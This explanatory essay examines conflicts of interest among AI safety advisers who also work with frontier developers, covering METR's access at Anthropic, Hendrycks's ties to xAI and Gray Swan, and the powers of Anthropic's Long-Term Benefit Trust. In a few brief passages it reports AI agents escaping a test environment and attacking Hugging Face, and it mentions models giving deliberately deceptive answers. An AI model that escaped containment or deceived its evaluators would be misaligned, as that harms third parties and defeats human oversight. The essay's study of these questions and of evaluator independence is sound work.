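# Conflicts of interest and confidentiality among AI safety advocates who also advise AI developers

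## Why the same experts advise AI developers and the public

Many people who advise governments and the public on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) also work with frontier AI developers ("developers"). These are the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. These advisers test developers' models, comment on their safety plans, sit on their boards, or run organisations that depend on their cooperation. Working with both sides can give an adviser a conflict of interest, which is a risk that what she stands to gain or lose will unduly sway her judgement. It can also give her information she has promised to keep confidential.

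A hypothetical safety researcher might spend Monday with a developer that pays her to criticise its tests of an unreleased model. On Tuesday she briefs a parliamentary committee that is drafting a law on such tests. On Friday she attends a closed international meeting where specialists from rival countries discuss what their governments might agree to. None of this need be improper, and the committee probably wants to hear from her because of her work for the developer.

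Still, a member of that committee might reasonably wonder whether her advice serves the public or her client, and what she may reveal on Tuesday or Friday of what she learned on Monday. The member might also wonder whether following her advice would produce rules that favour her client over its competitors.

Some experts come close to advising both AI developers and the public. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, wrote in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that it had taken steps towards placing its staff inside developers. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, has also testified in the US Senate on misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend.

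### The organisations

Campaign groups press for particular laws. For example, the nonprofit Fathom has pushed legislation to set up "independent verification organizations", outside bodies that would check developers' work, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a think tank that studies policy and publishes proposals. Four people from GovAI co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a long proposal for outside audits of AI developers. The paper argues that auditors should verify developers' safety claims with deep access to information that the public never sees.

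Third-party evaluators test AI systems. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, which carry out long computer tasks on their own. METR publishes its measurements and works with developers on evaluations and incident investigations.

Philanthropic funders pay for much of this work. The Audacious Project, an initiative housed at the conference organisation TED, gave METR its first institutional-scale funding.

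Government institutes test AI models. President Biden created the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2023 as a place where developers could voluntarily submit advanced models, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*. Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute.

The British institute both donates to METR and partners with it, so a government body helps fund an evaluator that relies on developers for access to their models.

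### What counts as a tie

An adviser, or the organisation that employs her, can have a tie to a developer in any of these forms:

- Pay, whether as salary, fee or contract. Anthropic is to pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it from the inside, as reported by Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Accenture also has a separate business arrangement with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to large companies.
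- Shares in the developer, or a right to acquire them. In Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) the company names the absence of such holdings as a condition of an evaluator's independence.
- A seat on the developer's board, or a place as trustee of a body that helps to govern it.
- Unpaid advice. No money changes hands, but the adviser gains standing, invitations and early news, all of which the developer can stop providing.
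- Free access to models. METR accepts no funding from AI companies, yet it uses large quantities of free tokens, the units in which developers meter the text that a model reads and writes.
- A funder's holdings. A charity may refuse every developer's money and still live on grants from a donor whose wealth consists partly of a developer's shares.
- Family and friendship. METR disclosed that some people on one of its evaluation projects had close personal relationships with staff at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff.
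- Past employment. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, worked at OpenAI and at DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory.
- Hoped-for employment. A researcher who may apply to a developer next year has a reason to avoid offending it this year. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and auditing in either direction.

Several of these can be present in a relationship that involves no payment. In a disclosure that NPR quoted, METR acknowledged that its work with unreleased models and its free computing "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". The disclosure is candid, and it explains the problem better than a statement that no developer funds the evaluator would.

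### Why the overlap exists

The most obvious reason is that a few companies hold the relevant knowledge. Most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly available products, and Brundage and colleagues expect such evidence to become less adequate over time. Developers may keep their most dangerous systems for internal use or offer them only to selected customers. They already withhold some details, such as how a model might help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, because publishing them could cause harm. The final answers of more complex systems may also reveal less about how those systems work, and more capable systems may give deliberately deceptive answers.

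It also matters when experts get access to a model. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Apollo Research argues that the tests evaluators have usually run on a finished model shortly before release could not have caught this, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Hobbhahn had made a similar point that month in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), saying that public release was no longer the important barrier to harm. If he is right, an expert who has only used the public version of a model can tell a committee little about some of the worst risks.

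Brundage and colleagues think developers should publish more but that this would not be enough, and at least one developer agrees that it would not. Anthropic says that some of its safety information would be useful to malicious actors and that some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has conceded a weakness in the reports it does publish, which run to hundreds of pages: "We are still the ones choosing what to include and omit," he wrote, as quoted by Ball (2026) in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

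Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares its position with that of a large bank, though the company calls the comparison imperfect. Regulators station examiners inside a large bank because it understands its own risks better than any outsider. An important difference is that bank examiners work for the regulator, whereas Anthropic chooses its own evaluators.

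There are few specialists. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told NPR that the evaluation field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, thought that anyone with the necessary expertise would probably have come into contact with the companies at some point in their career.

Conrad Stosz, for example, once led CAISI. He is now head of governance at Transluce, a nonprofit that has tested systems for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and he chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group that is drafting good practice for the whole field. He also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* with 47 others, including staff of METR, Apollo Research and Fathom. NPR and the Associated Press both interviewed him when they looked into outside testing in autumn 2026. A reader who consults the paper,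 the forum and the press coverage may therefore think that several independent sources agree, even though Stosz contributed to all of them.

Some of the proposal's authors work for organisations that would carry out the audits it recommends. They therefore have an interest in the proposal, which calls for rapid growth in the number of auditors and so in their own line of work. That is no reason to dismiss it, since few people outside the field would know how to write it. The paper states that authorship implies neither agreement with every claim nor endorsement by anyone's employer.

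More funding does not quickly enlarge the community. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised 71 million dollars in six months, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026). But Barnes said METR was struggling to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

Experts who have worked for a developer are not always friendly to developers. Barnes left OpenAI in 2022, after three years there, partly because she thought a neutral outside organisation should be developing evaluations. By her own account in TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, she had been one of the company's most openly critical employees. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns and now leads the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI safety. He says that the companies "have all the bargaining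 power" over those who test their models. A committee can learn from a witness's former employment where she gained her expertise, but it is much weaker evidence of whether she favours developers.

Governments need people who understand both the technology and the public's side of the argument. Brundage and colleagues observe that most governments struggle to build and retain expertise, adapt to new kinds of model and match the pace of the private sector, so they seek outside help. The British government partnered with METR when the government began testing models. METR now also has a contract to help the European AI Office, which supervises powerful models under the European Union's AI Act, work out how to assess the risk that humans lose control of AI. METR works with developers too, and has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

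These reasons explain why an adviser must get close to developers, but not why a developer should choose her, pay her or set her timetable. The case for these present arrangements is much weaker. Stosz pointed out to the Associated Press that the companies were promising to write their own terms and pick their own evaluators, rather than asking for more oversight from CAISI, which was equipped to provide it. Stanciuc reported that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better than paying its evaluator directly. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release, although under a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

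Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors under public supervision, rather than leaving all auditing to the state, because they worry about concentrating power over AI in a single institution and about governments' lack of expertise. But this arrangement depends on a supervisor with real authority, and according to NPR, no law yet requires developers to submit to third-party evaluation.

### Why the matter sharpened in autumn 2026

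For years these ties mostly concerned people inside the field, but that changed within a few weeks. In September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, Amodei called for evaluators to have lasting access to developers' internal systems and be free to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence", Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already discussing an industry body to test advanced models before deployment. A July essay by Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had prompted those talks, according to Rubio-Licht (2026) in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*.

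At the end of September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI (xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary White House pledge committing their companies to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". By mid-October, six METR employees had desks, company hardware and access to internal systems at Anthropic, Reuters reported in *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

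After developers promised outside scrutiny, people began to ask who was providing it. Infobae asked this about METR in a headline and answered by listing former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and funders with links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on research into AI risk. A public dispute over METR's funding followed. METR says it takes no money from the developers it evaluates or from their staff.

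Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, told the Associated Press that the leading AI companies were using safety to keep competitors out of their market. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly, was more charitable in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. He thought that many of the views about safety were "very genuinely held", but that the companies voicing them were also commercially vulnerable to cheaper rivals.

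## What a conflict of interest is and how ties affect judgement

A person can sincerely hold a view and still stand to gain from it, which von Thun acknowledged could be true of the AI companies. The idea of a conflict of interest is meant for such cases. Much of the careful work on it comes from medicine, where drug companies pay many of the doctors who prescribe their drugs and the researchers who test them.

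The political theorist Dennis Thompson gave the standard definition of a conflict of interest in *Understanding financial conflicts of interest* (1993), an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. He described it as "a set of conditions" in which professional judgement about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest" (quoted in Spevick, *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*, 2003). An expert committee revised this definition for the US Institute of Medicine's report *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice* (2009). The report's chapter *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict as circumstances that create a risk of such influence, on actions as well as judgement.

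The primary interest is the duty a role exists to serve. For a doctor it might be the patient's welfare, and for someone advising a parliamentary committee on AI it is giving accurate advice. The secondary interest is anything else the person in that role stands to gain or lose. The medical committee counted professional advancement, recognition and favours to friends and family as well as money, and it thought most of these legitimate, even desirable, within limits. They become a problem when they carry more weight in a decision than they should. How much weight they should carry depends on the setting, and the committee set no numerical limit.

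Later authors have dropped important words from the definition. MacKenzie and Cronstein (2006), in *Conflict of Interest*, define it as judgement that "is unduly influenced", which would mean that a person has no conflict until her judgement has been compromised. *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials*, a review of hand surgery research, omits "unduly", so any influence would count.

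### Risk without wrongdoing

Under the 2009 definition, a conflict of interest exists whether or not the interest has swayed anyone. Saying that an adviser has one describes her situation and doesn't criticize her character. People accused of a conflict often reply that they would never let money affect their decisions, which may be true but doesn't show that they have no conflict.

The National Academies' committee gave two reasons for not investigating motives case by case: outsiders usually cannot work out why a professional made a decision, and a serious attempt to find out would be slow and intrusive. The committee also rejected the reply that professionals should be judged by their results, because many people who rely on a professional's decision cannot assess it, and those who can may be able to do so only after the damage is done. This is also a problem in AI, where a legislator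 who reads an expert's opinion of tests on an unreleased model has no way to repeat the tests.

A conflict of interest is different from bias, which is a slant in the judgement itself. An adviser can have a conflict and still judge fairly, or have no conflict and judge badly because she is fond of a theory. Corruption is deliberate, as when an adviser takes money in return for a finding. Ethical Systems' *Conflicts of Interest* attributes much of the problem to unintentional bias among well-meaning professionals rather than to corruption. The medical committee thought that once a gift has distorted a decision, the matter becomes a different offence, such as scientific misconduct, and calls for different procedures.

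A conflict of commitment concerns time and effort. An evaluator's employee who spends two days a week on an outside campaign may be neglecting her job even if the campaign does not affect her findings.

The committee called a clash between two duties a conflict of obligation. Its example was a doctor who must keep a patient's contagious disease confidential but also protect the people he might infect. An AI adviser could face something similar if she learned of a dangerous flaw under a non-disclosure agreement. Her promise of confidentiality and her duty to warn could both be considered primary. If she also keeps quiet because she fears losing the contract, she has a conflict of interest as well.

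### Actual, potential and apparent conflicts

Many policies sort conflicts of interest into actual, potential and apparent. In the most useful version, an adviser has an actual conflict if she holds a developer's shares while advising on a bill that affects the developer. She has a potential conflict if she holds the shares and the committee she advises may take up AI next year. She has an apparent conflict if a reasonable outsider would suspect she has a stake but she doesn't, perhaps because she sold the shares last year.

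The National Academies' committee disliked the distinction between actual and perceived conflicts. The distinction lets people suppose that a conflict is actual only once someone has favoured the secondary interest, and that anything less is minor. It also invites accusations from people who know little about the case or have already made up their minds. The committee wanted people to be accused of a conflict only in circumstances that a written policy specifies, based on past experience. That seems wise in a small field like AI safety, where almost all the people have met one another.

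### How severe a conflict is

Conflicts come in degrees. The committee measured them by how likely undue influence is and by how much harm it would do.

The likelihood depends partly on the value of the secondary interest, which the committee would normally compare with typical income in the profession or with an organisation's budget. A $60,000 fee means more to a freelancer than to a large consulting firm. The likelihood also depends on how long and close the relationship is, so years on an advisory board raise it more than one paid speech does. It also depends on how much discretion the person has. Someone who runs a fixed set of tests and reports the scores has less room to be generous than someone who must say whether a safety plan is "adequate".

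The harm depends on how important the primary interest is, how many people the decision affects and whether anyone can hold the adviser to account. Advice on a national law involves an important interest and affects many people. Independent review reduces the danger, but the committee insisted that the reviewers have no conflicts of their own, a condition that is hard to meet with only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world.

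A severe conflict need not end the relationship. The committee accepted that, as an exception, a scientist with a patent on a discovery might help design its first clinical trial if the trial needed her knowledge to be safe. The same argument could support an AI expert's work for a developer, but only if the work needed that particular expert and safeguards were in place.

### Shares and a retainer compared

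Suppose an adviser holds $400,000 in shares of a developer. The developer also pays her a retainer of $60,000 a year, which it can decline to renew. A parliamentary committee asks for her opinion of a bill that would cut the company's value by 3%.

If the bill passed, her $400,000 in shares would lose 3% of their value, a one-time loss of $12,000. She would lose $60,000 a year if the developer dropped her for supporting it. A newspaper would probably lead with the $400,000, even though she would lose more by being dropped.

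The gap grows when we count only the losses she could cause by speaking up. The shares fall if the bill passes, whether or not she supports it. If her support raised the chance of its passing by five percentage points, speaking up would cost her an average of $600 in share value (5% of $12,000). If it also raised the chance of losing the retainer by ten points, that would cost her an average of $6,000 in the first year alone. On these assumptions, the retainer is the bigger stake once speaking up adds more than one percentage point to the risk of non-renewal.

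A harsh enough bill would make her shares the larger stake. If they fell by 15%, she would lose as much as one year's retainer, and if the bill halved the company's value, she would lose $200,000. Which tie is more serious therefore depends on the question she is advising on, and selling her shares before commenting on the mild bill would remove only the smaller stake.

### Hard cases

If a developer pays an adviser one dollar a year, the money won't tempt her, but the post may carry the same perks as unpaid advice, along with regular meetings with people she comes to like. The medical committee warned that even pens and cheap meals can help build relationships that influence doctors without their noticing. The strength of the tie depends on everything she would lose if the arrangement ended, and the size of the fee is a poor guide to that.

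Shares pledged to charity are a harder case. If the adviser with $400,000 in shares had promised all of them to a charity, the mild bill would cost her nothing, but it would cost the charity $12,000, and she presumably chose a charity she cares about. A donor who believes her gifts save lives might mind that loss more than one of her own. A binding pledge does remove the prospect of getting rich from the shares, which should reassure the public somewhat, but she still has an interest in the share price until somebody sells them.

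A spouse's shares matter nearly as much as one's own, since most couples share the benefit. The difficulty is mostly practical, because the spouse has taken on no public duty and the medical committee recognised a privacy interest in such information.

The hope of a future job can also create a conflict of interest. MacKenzie and Cronstein list the desire for promotion and the need to compete for research funding among the strong influences on doctors. An adviser who has an interview at a developer next week plainly has a conflict. On a strict reading, an adviser who thinks she might apply some day also has a secondary interest, but so do many people in the field, and nobody can check who has such hopes. A workable rule has to be based on something others can observe, such as an application or an offer.

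### Whether convictions count

The hardest case is an adviser who belongs to a movement with strong views, such as effective altruism. Scholars disagree about whether convictions can count as a conflict of interest.

*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) quotes the philosopher Michael Davis, who defines an interest as "any influence, loyalty, concern, emotion, or other feature of a situation" that tends to make someone's judgement less reliable than usual. This definition is broad enough to include beliefs, and the hand surgery review likewise lists personal and professional opinions among non-financial conflicts. On this view, a campaigner's belief that AI may kill everyone is a conflict if it makes her a worse judge of a test result, and the same is true of her opponent's belief that such fears are science fiction.

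There are good reasons not to treat an expert's beliefs as a conflict of interest. A committee consults her for her opinion of the subject, so that opinion is hardly a secondary interest that gets in the way. She can remove a financial conflict by selling her shares, but she can't dispose of a belief like that. A rule that excluded everyone with convictions about AI risk would leave the committee with people who had given the subject little thought. And if everyone were considered to have a conflict, an adviser on a developer's retainer could more easily dismiss hers as nothing unusual.

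Still, the broad view has some merit. The National Academies' committee concentrated on money because money is easier to measure and regulate than other interests, and because companies exert their influence mainly through it, not because the committee thought it more corrupting. Those reasons don't show that loyalty to a cause is harmless.

A sensible way to separate an adviser's interests from her beliefs is to consider what she would lose by changing her mind. If she would lose a post at a campaign group, grants from a sympathetic donor or most of her friends, she has ordinary secondary interests, whether her career is built on concern about AI risk or scepticism about it. The belief alone is better treated as a viewpoint, which a committee can balance by hearing from people who reject it. The distinction is not sharp, because people's convictions and careers tend to develop together.

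### Evidence from sponsored drug studies

The largest body of evidence on whether ties of this kind shift what experts conclude concerns drug companies. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, pooled 75 papers that had compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded in other ways.

Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report favourable results on whether a product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). Their conclusions also matched their results less often.

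Poor technique does not seem to explain the gap. The reviewers found no difference on most standard measures of method, and sponsored studies did better on blinding, the practice of hiding who receives which treatment. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists several other things sponsors can influence, including how researchers frame the question, which results they report and how they word the conclusion.

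In the same article, Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, called this "definitive evidence" of bias. That is stronger than the review's own grades for the evidence, which were moderate for the finding on results and low for the finding on conclusions. Companies may also fund the drugs most likely to work, which would produce some of the gap without bias.

### Experiments on partisan roles

The Cochrane reviewers compared published studies, so they could not tell whether anyone had deliberately skewed a result. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argued in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that professionals are often unaware of how far their conflicts have compromised them. They called this "moral seduction". Researchers can test part of the idea by asking people to drop a partisan role and paying them to be accurate.

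In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) first studied 139 professional auditors from one of America's four largest accounting firms. Each read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, against 21% for those who imagined working for the investor (p = .037). Their own valuations also leaned towards the company, but the difference was not statistically significant. Whether the auditors made their own valuations before or after seeing the company's made no significant difference.

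In the second experiment, 112 members of the public took part in groups of four, each with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each side. They negotiated the sale of a fictional firm that a panel of professors had valued at $14 million. Each agent then gave the experimenters a private estimate of the firm's value, and received a bonus if it was close to the professors' figure. Sellers' agents valued the firm at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million, although all of them had read the same material.

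The agents knew their role had affected their estimates, but they underestimated how much. Sellers' agents thought it had raised their estimates by about $0.9 million, and buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by about $0.1 million. Together, they acknowledged roughly $1 million of a gap of nearly $8 million.

The payment scheme did not significantly affect these private estimates. Agents on a flat $9 fee gave estimates that favoured their side, as did agents who earned more when their side did well or who hoped for repeat business. In a third experiment everyone received the flat fee, and the gap appeared again ($16.5 million against $11.3 million). Many agents were also overconfident. Although 57% bet that their estimate was within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, only 25% were right.

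This suggests that working for one side can be enough to affect an adviser's judgement, even if the pay is one dollar a year. It does not show that the size of a payment is irrelevant, because the second experiment had only 56 agents spread over three pay schemes, and the sums were a few dollars.

### Evidence from technology and AI research

Recent studies of AI research mostly count ties to industry. Bosten and Kleinberg examined 58,687 papers on language processing published since 2000 and found that 27.65% had at least one author affiliated with a company, rising to more than one in three in 2024. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, examined funding acknowledgements in about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Industry had funded about 10% of the papers from 2018 to 2022. Of these industry-funded papers, 12% were highly cited,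 compared with 2% of papers with no declared funding.

Neither study tested whether the findings favoured the companies. Bosten and Kleinberg say that the effects on research are "yet to be determined".

Research on social media comes a little closer, and two of the companies involved, Google and Meta, also build frontier AI models. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) checked 295 papers from leading journals and found that 49% had an author with recent ties to a platform company. These ties were unusually common in work on how people share misinformation and sparse in work on platform dynamics. One would expect this pattern if companies preferred research that blamed users, but the study could not show that industry money had caused it.

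Companies can produce such a pattern without changing anyone's mind. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial selection", in which a company funds researchers whose honest views already suit it and then does not interfere with their work. Suppose five of ten evaluators like a developer's safety plan and five don't, and the developer gives access only to the five who do. Their reports will agree, and each will be sincere. Checking every evaluator for bias would find nothing, because the distortion comes from the developer's choice of evaluators.

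The same article gives an example of how choices of method can bias a result. Meta's researchers used a lenient statistical threshold in a study of the platform's benefits to well-being. Studies done with Meta on possible harm to the 2020 US election applied a stricter correction. Under that correction, a 2.6% drop in votes for Trump among people who left the platform was not significant, but it would have been under the lenient threshold. There is a possible innocent explanation for the stricter correction, because researchers who test many outcomes at once should correct for doing so.

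### How far the results carry over

The auditors are probably the best match for AI evaluators. A client draws up its accounts and the auditor accepts or rejects them, much as a developer writes a safety report and an evaluator comments on it. The auditors were also judging cases that the rules did not settle, and experts on AI safety have few settled standards. It is therefore reasonable to expect even honest evaluators to lean somewhat towards the developer, but neither the eight-point gap between the two groups of auditors nor Cochrane's ratios are a guide to how much.

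It is also less clear in AI which way ties to a developer would bias judgement. A drug company wants its drug to work, so Cochrane's reviewers knew which results to count as favourable. A developer about to release a model would like to hear that it is safe, but an alarming finding can also help the developer by advertising the model's power or supporting rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Anyone repeating the Cochrane review for AI safety would first have to decide, case by case, which findings the developer was hoping for.

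## Advisers, trustees and board members with two roles

People with a dual role in AI safety hold a post with a developer while also advising, judging or campaigning on developers in another post. They may keep both roles for years, whereas Moore's volunteers took sides after a single negotiation.

### Dan Hendrycks and xAI

Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that researches and campaigns on the dangers of AI. He has also advised Elon Musk's company xAI on safety since 2023. He told TIME that, to avoid conflicts of interest, he held no shares in xAI and took a salary of $1 a year. In November 2024 he became an adviser to Scale AI, which labels the data that companies use to train their models. That post paid $12 a year and included no shares, according to *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* (Goldman, 2024).

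He joined xAI because he expected it to become a leading developer whatever he did, given Musk's wealth. He considered competition between developers the largest source of risk, and he wanted to be in a position to make xAI's systems safer.

Hendrycks's pay comes to only $13 a year, but the xAI post also gives him regular contact with Musk, one of the few people who can decide how a frontier developer behaves. If he criticized xAI harshly in public, he might lose that access and whatever influence it gives him. When Hendrycks joined Scale AI, Musk had just received a post in the incoming Trump administration, and Goldman suggested that hiring Hendrycks might help Scale AI strengthen its own ties to the administration.

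In October 2025, a few months after xAI's chatbot Grok produced antisemitic remarks, Hendrycks praised xAI at a technology conference for adding checks and delays before releasing updates. He also said Musk took safety "much more seriously" than other AI companies did (Observer, 2025), and cited Musk's support for SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, as evidence.

These may well be his honest opinions, and Musk did support the bill. But Hendrycks was comparing a company he advises with its competitors, and the comparison was generous to that company. Anthropic had told California's governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it did not endorse the bill. Someone who wants to know which developer is the most careful should ask a second expert.

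Hendrycks is open about the tie. SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), his biography for an AI conference in Singapore, discloses his xAI post, his $1 salary and his lack of shares.

### Gray Swan and the California bill

Hendrycks had more money at stake in July 2024, when he owned part of Gray Swan, a new company that sells tools for making AI systems more secure. The lobbying arm of CAIS had helped to draft SB 1047, a bill that would have set safety standards for AI developers.

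Gray Swan launched publicly on 16 July. Three days later, Pirate Wires (2024) alleged that Hendrycks could have a significant conflict of interest, because the company's tools seemed well suited to supplying the auditing data the bill would require. If so, he stood to profit from a law he was helping to write.

Gray Swan (2024) replied on 25 July that it took no position on the bill, would not design products to meet the bill's auditing requirements, and would never become a compliance auditor. It also announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser.

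The amount he gave up is uncertain. The blog Astral Codex Ten, whose author supported the bill, put it at about $20 million and blamed "trolls" for inventing the conflict. The company had just launched and had no market price, so that figure can only be an estimate, but even a tenth of it would be a lot of money to give up over an accusation.

The company's denial does not fully rebut the accusation, because a law that made developers spend more on safety might have increased demand for Gray Swan's tools even if no auditor ever used them. Under the medical definition, that is enough for a conflict, whatever Hendrycks's motives were. He ended the financial part of the conflict by giving up his shares, but only after a hostile article, although he already knew about both the bill and the company. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

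### How Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust works

Anthropic has given some outsiders a formal role in its governance. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has seats for five trustees, who choose some of the company's directors. The Trust shares the company's stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

The Trust's power comes from its Class T shares, which carry the right to elect and remove particular directors but have almost no financial value. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who designed the arrangement, explain it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. At first the trustees could elect one of five directors. That number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money.

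Anthropic's board had seven seats by October 2026, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The Trust fills four, common shareholders fill two and investors with preferred shares fill one. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, hold the two common shareholder seats.

One of the Trust's four seats had been empty since May, when the director Jay Kreps resigned. If the directors split according to who elected them, the vote would be three against three, and loops notes that the chief executive breaks ties. The trustees are supposed to control a majority of the board, but until they fill the seat, the directors they elected could lose a vote to the chief executive, whom the board oversees.

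The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They would have to elect directors willing to do it. Anthropic must tell them in advance about certain major decisions, and they can request information they reasonably need. The company may refuse in order to protect customers' confidential information, or if the burden of answering would clearly outweigh the benefit.

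Trustees own no Anthropic shares and do not share in its profits, which removes the most obvious reason to favour the company's share price over the public. Anthropic says it pays them "only for their time and service" but does not give the amount.

The trustees still depend on the company in other ways. Anthropic's board picked the first trustees. The trustees now elect their own successors, but they must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. They serve one-year terms, so a trustee who wants to stay needs re-election every year, and the chief executive can give his opinion each time, though he has no vote. This looks more like the renewable retainer in the earlier example than like a judge's tenure.

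Anthropic has said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and that the required supermajority grows over time. Fortune (2026) reported that investors could use such a vote to terminate the Trust. loops found no procedure for this in the company's certificate of incorporation and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

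If Anthropic sells shares to the public as planned, its seven co-founders will together hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). These matters include the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If so, the trustees can restrain the company's leaders only as long as those leaders and their staff allow it.

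### Trustees from think tanks

Several trustees have also held posts at think tanks that advise governments on AI. Richard Fontaine, who joined in 2025, is chief executive of the Center for a New American Security, which specialises in defence and foreign policy. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace when he joined in January 2026. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve and a distinguished fellow at the Brookings Institution, joined later, while Cuéllar was still a trustee.

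Fontaine's two posts are harder to keep apart than Bernanke's, because Fontaine runs his think tank. Reuters reported that the Trump administration blacklisted Anthropic at points during 2026, and a defence think tank would be expected to have opinions about that. A CNAS analyst who thought the government was right would know that her chief executive helps to choose Anthropic's directors, and she might tone down her report without anyone asking her to. Nothing public shows that this has happened, but the conflict would be institutional, so Fontaine could not remove it by declining to write about Anthropic himself.

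Bernanke does not direct Brookings, so his dual role mostly affects his own work. Anthropic says he will contribute to its research on how AI is changing the economy. When he speaks in public about AI and jobs, his audience should know that he also helps the company study them.

Anthropic stressed in all three announcements that trustees have no financial stake. It did not explain how CNAS, Carnegie or Brookings would handle research that affects the company.

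Cuéllar advised California on regulating frontier models before he became a trustee. The working group he co-led with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li published its final report in June 2025, and Anthropic (2026) announced his trusteeship the following January. His posts at Carnegie and the Trust did overlap, from January until he left Carnegie that summer. When he joined the Trust, he also chaired the board of the Hewlett Foundation, a large charitable funder.

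In August 2026 Cuéllar left the Trust to become Anthropic's first Chief Global Affairs Officer (San Francisco Daily Journal, *Former Justice Cuéllar joins Anthropic as global affairs chief*, 2026). The job includes managing the company's relations with the US government, according to Reuters. About 14 months earlier, he had been advising a state on how to regulate AI developers.

Each step was public, and a company could reasonably want a former judge with his experience. But the last step exposes a gap in the Trust's safeguards. Trustees may not own shares, but they may apparently take a senior job with the company they have been overseeing, and such jobs usually come with shares. Anthropic did not say when it first discussed the job with him or mention a waiting period. If the talks began while he was a trustee, he was overseeing a company that might soon employ him.

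Two of the original trustees left because of their other work. Jason Matheny, chief executive of the think tank RAND, stepped down in December 2023, a few months after Anthropic announced his appointment. The stated reason was to avoid potential conflicts with RAND's policy work. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, left in April 2024 to become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, which the government has since renamed CAISI.

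Matheny's reason could apply to the head of almost any think tank that works on AI policy. The Trust later appointed Fontaine and Cuéllar while both were running think tanks, with no explanation in either announcement of why Matheny's concern did not apply to them. His position was perhaps more awkward than theirs because RAND does much of its research under contract to the government.

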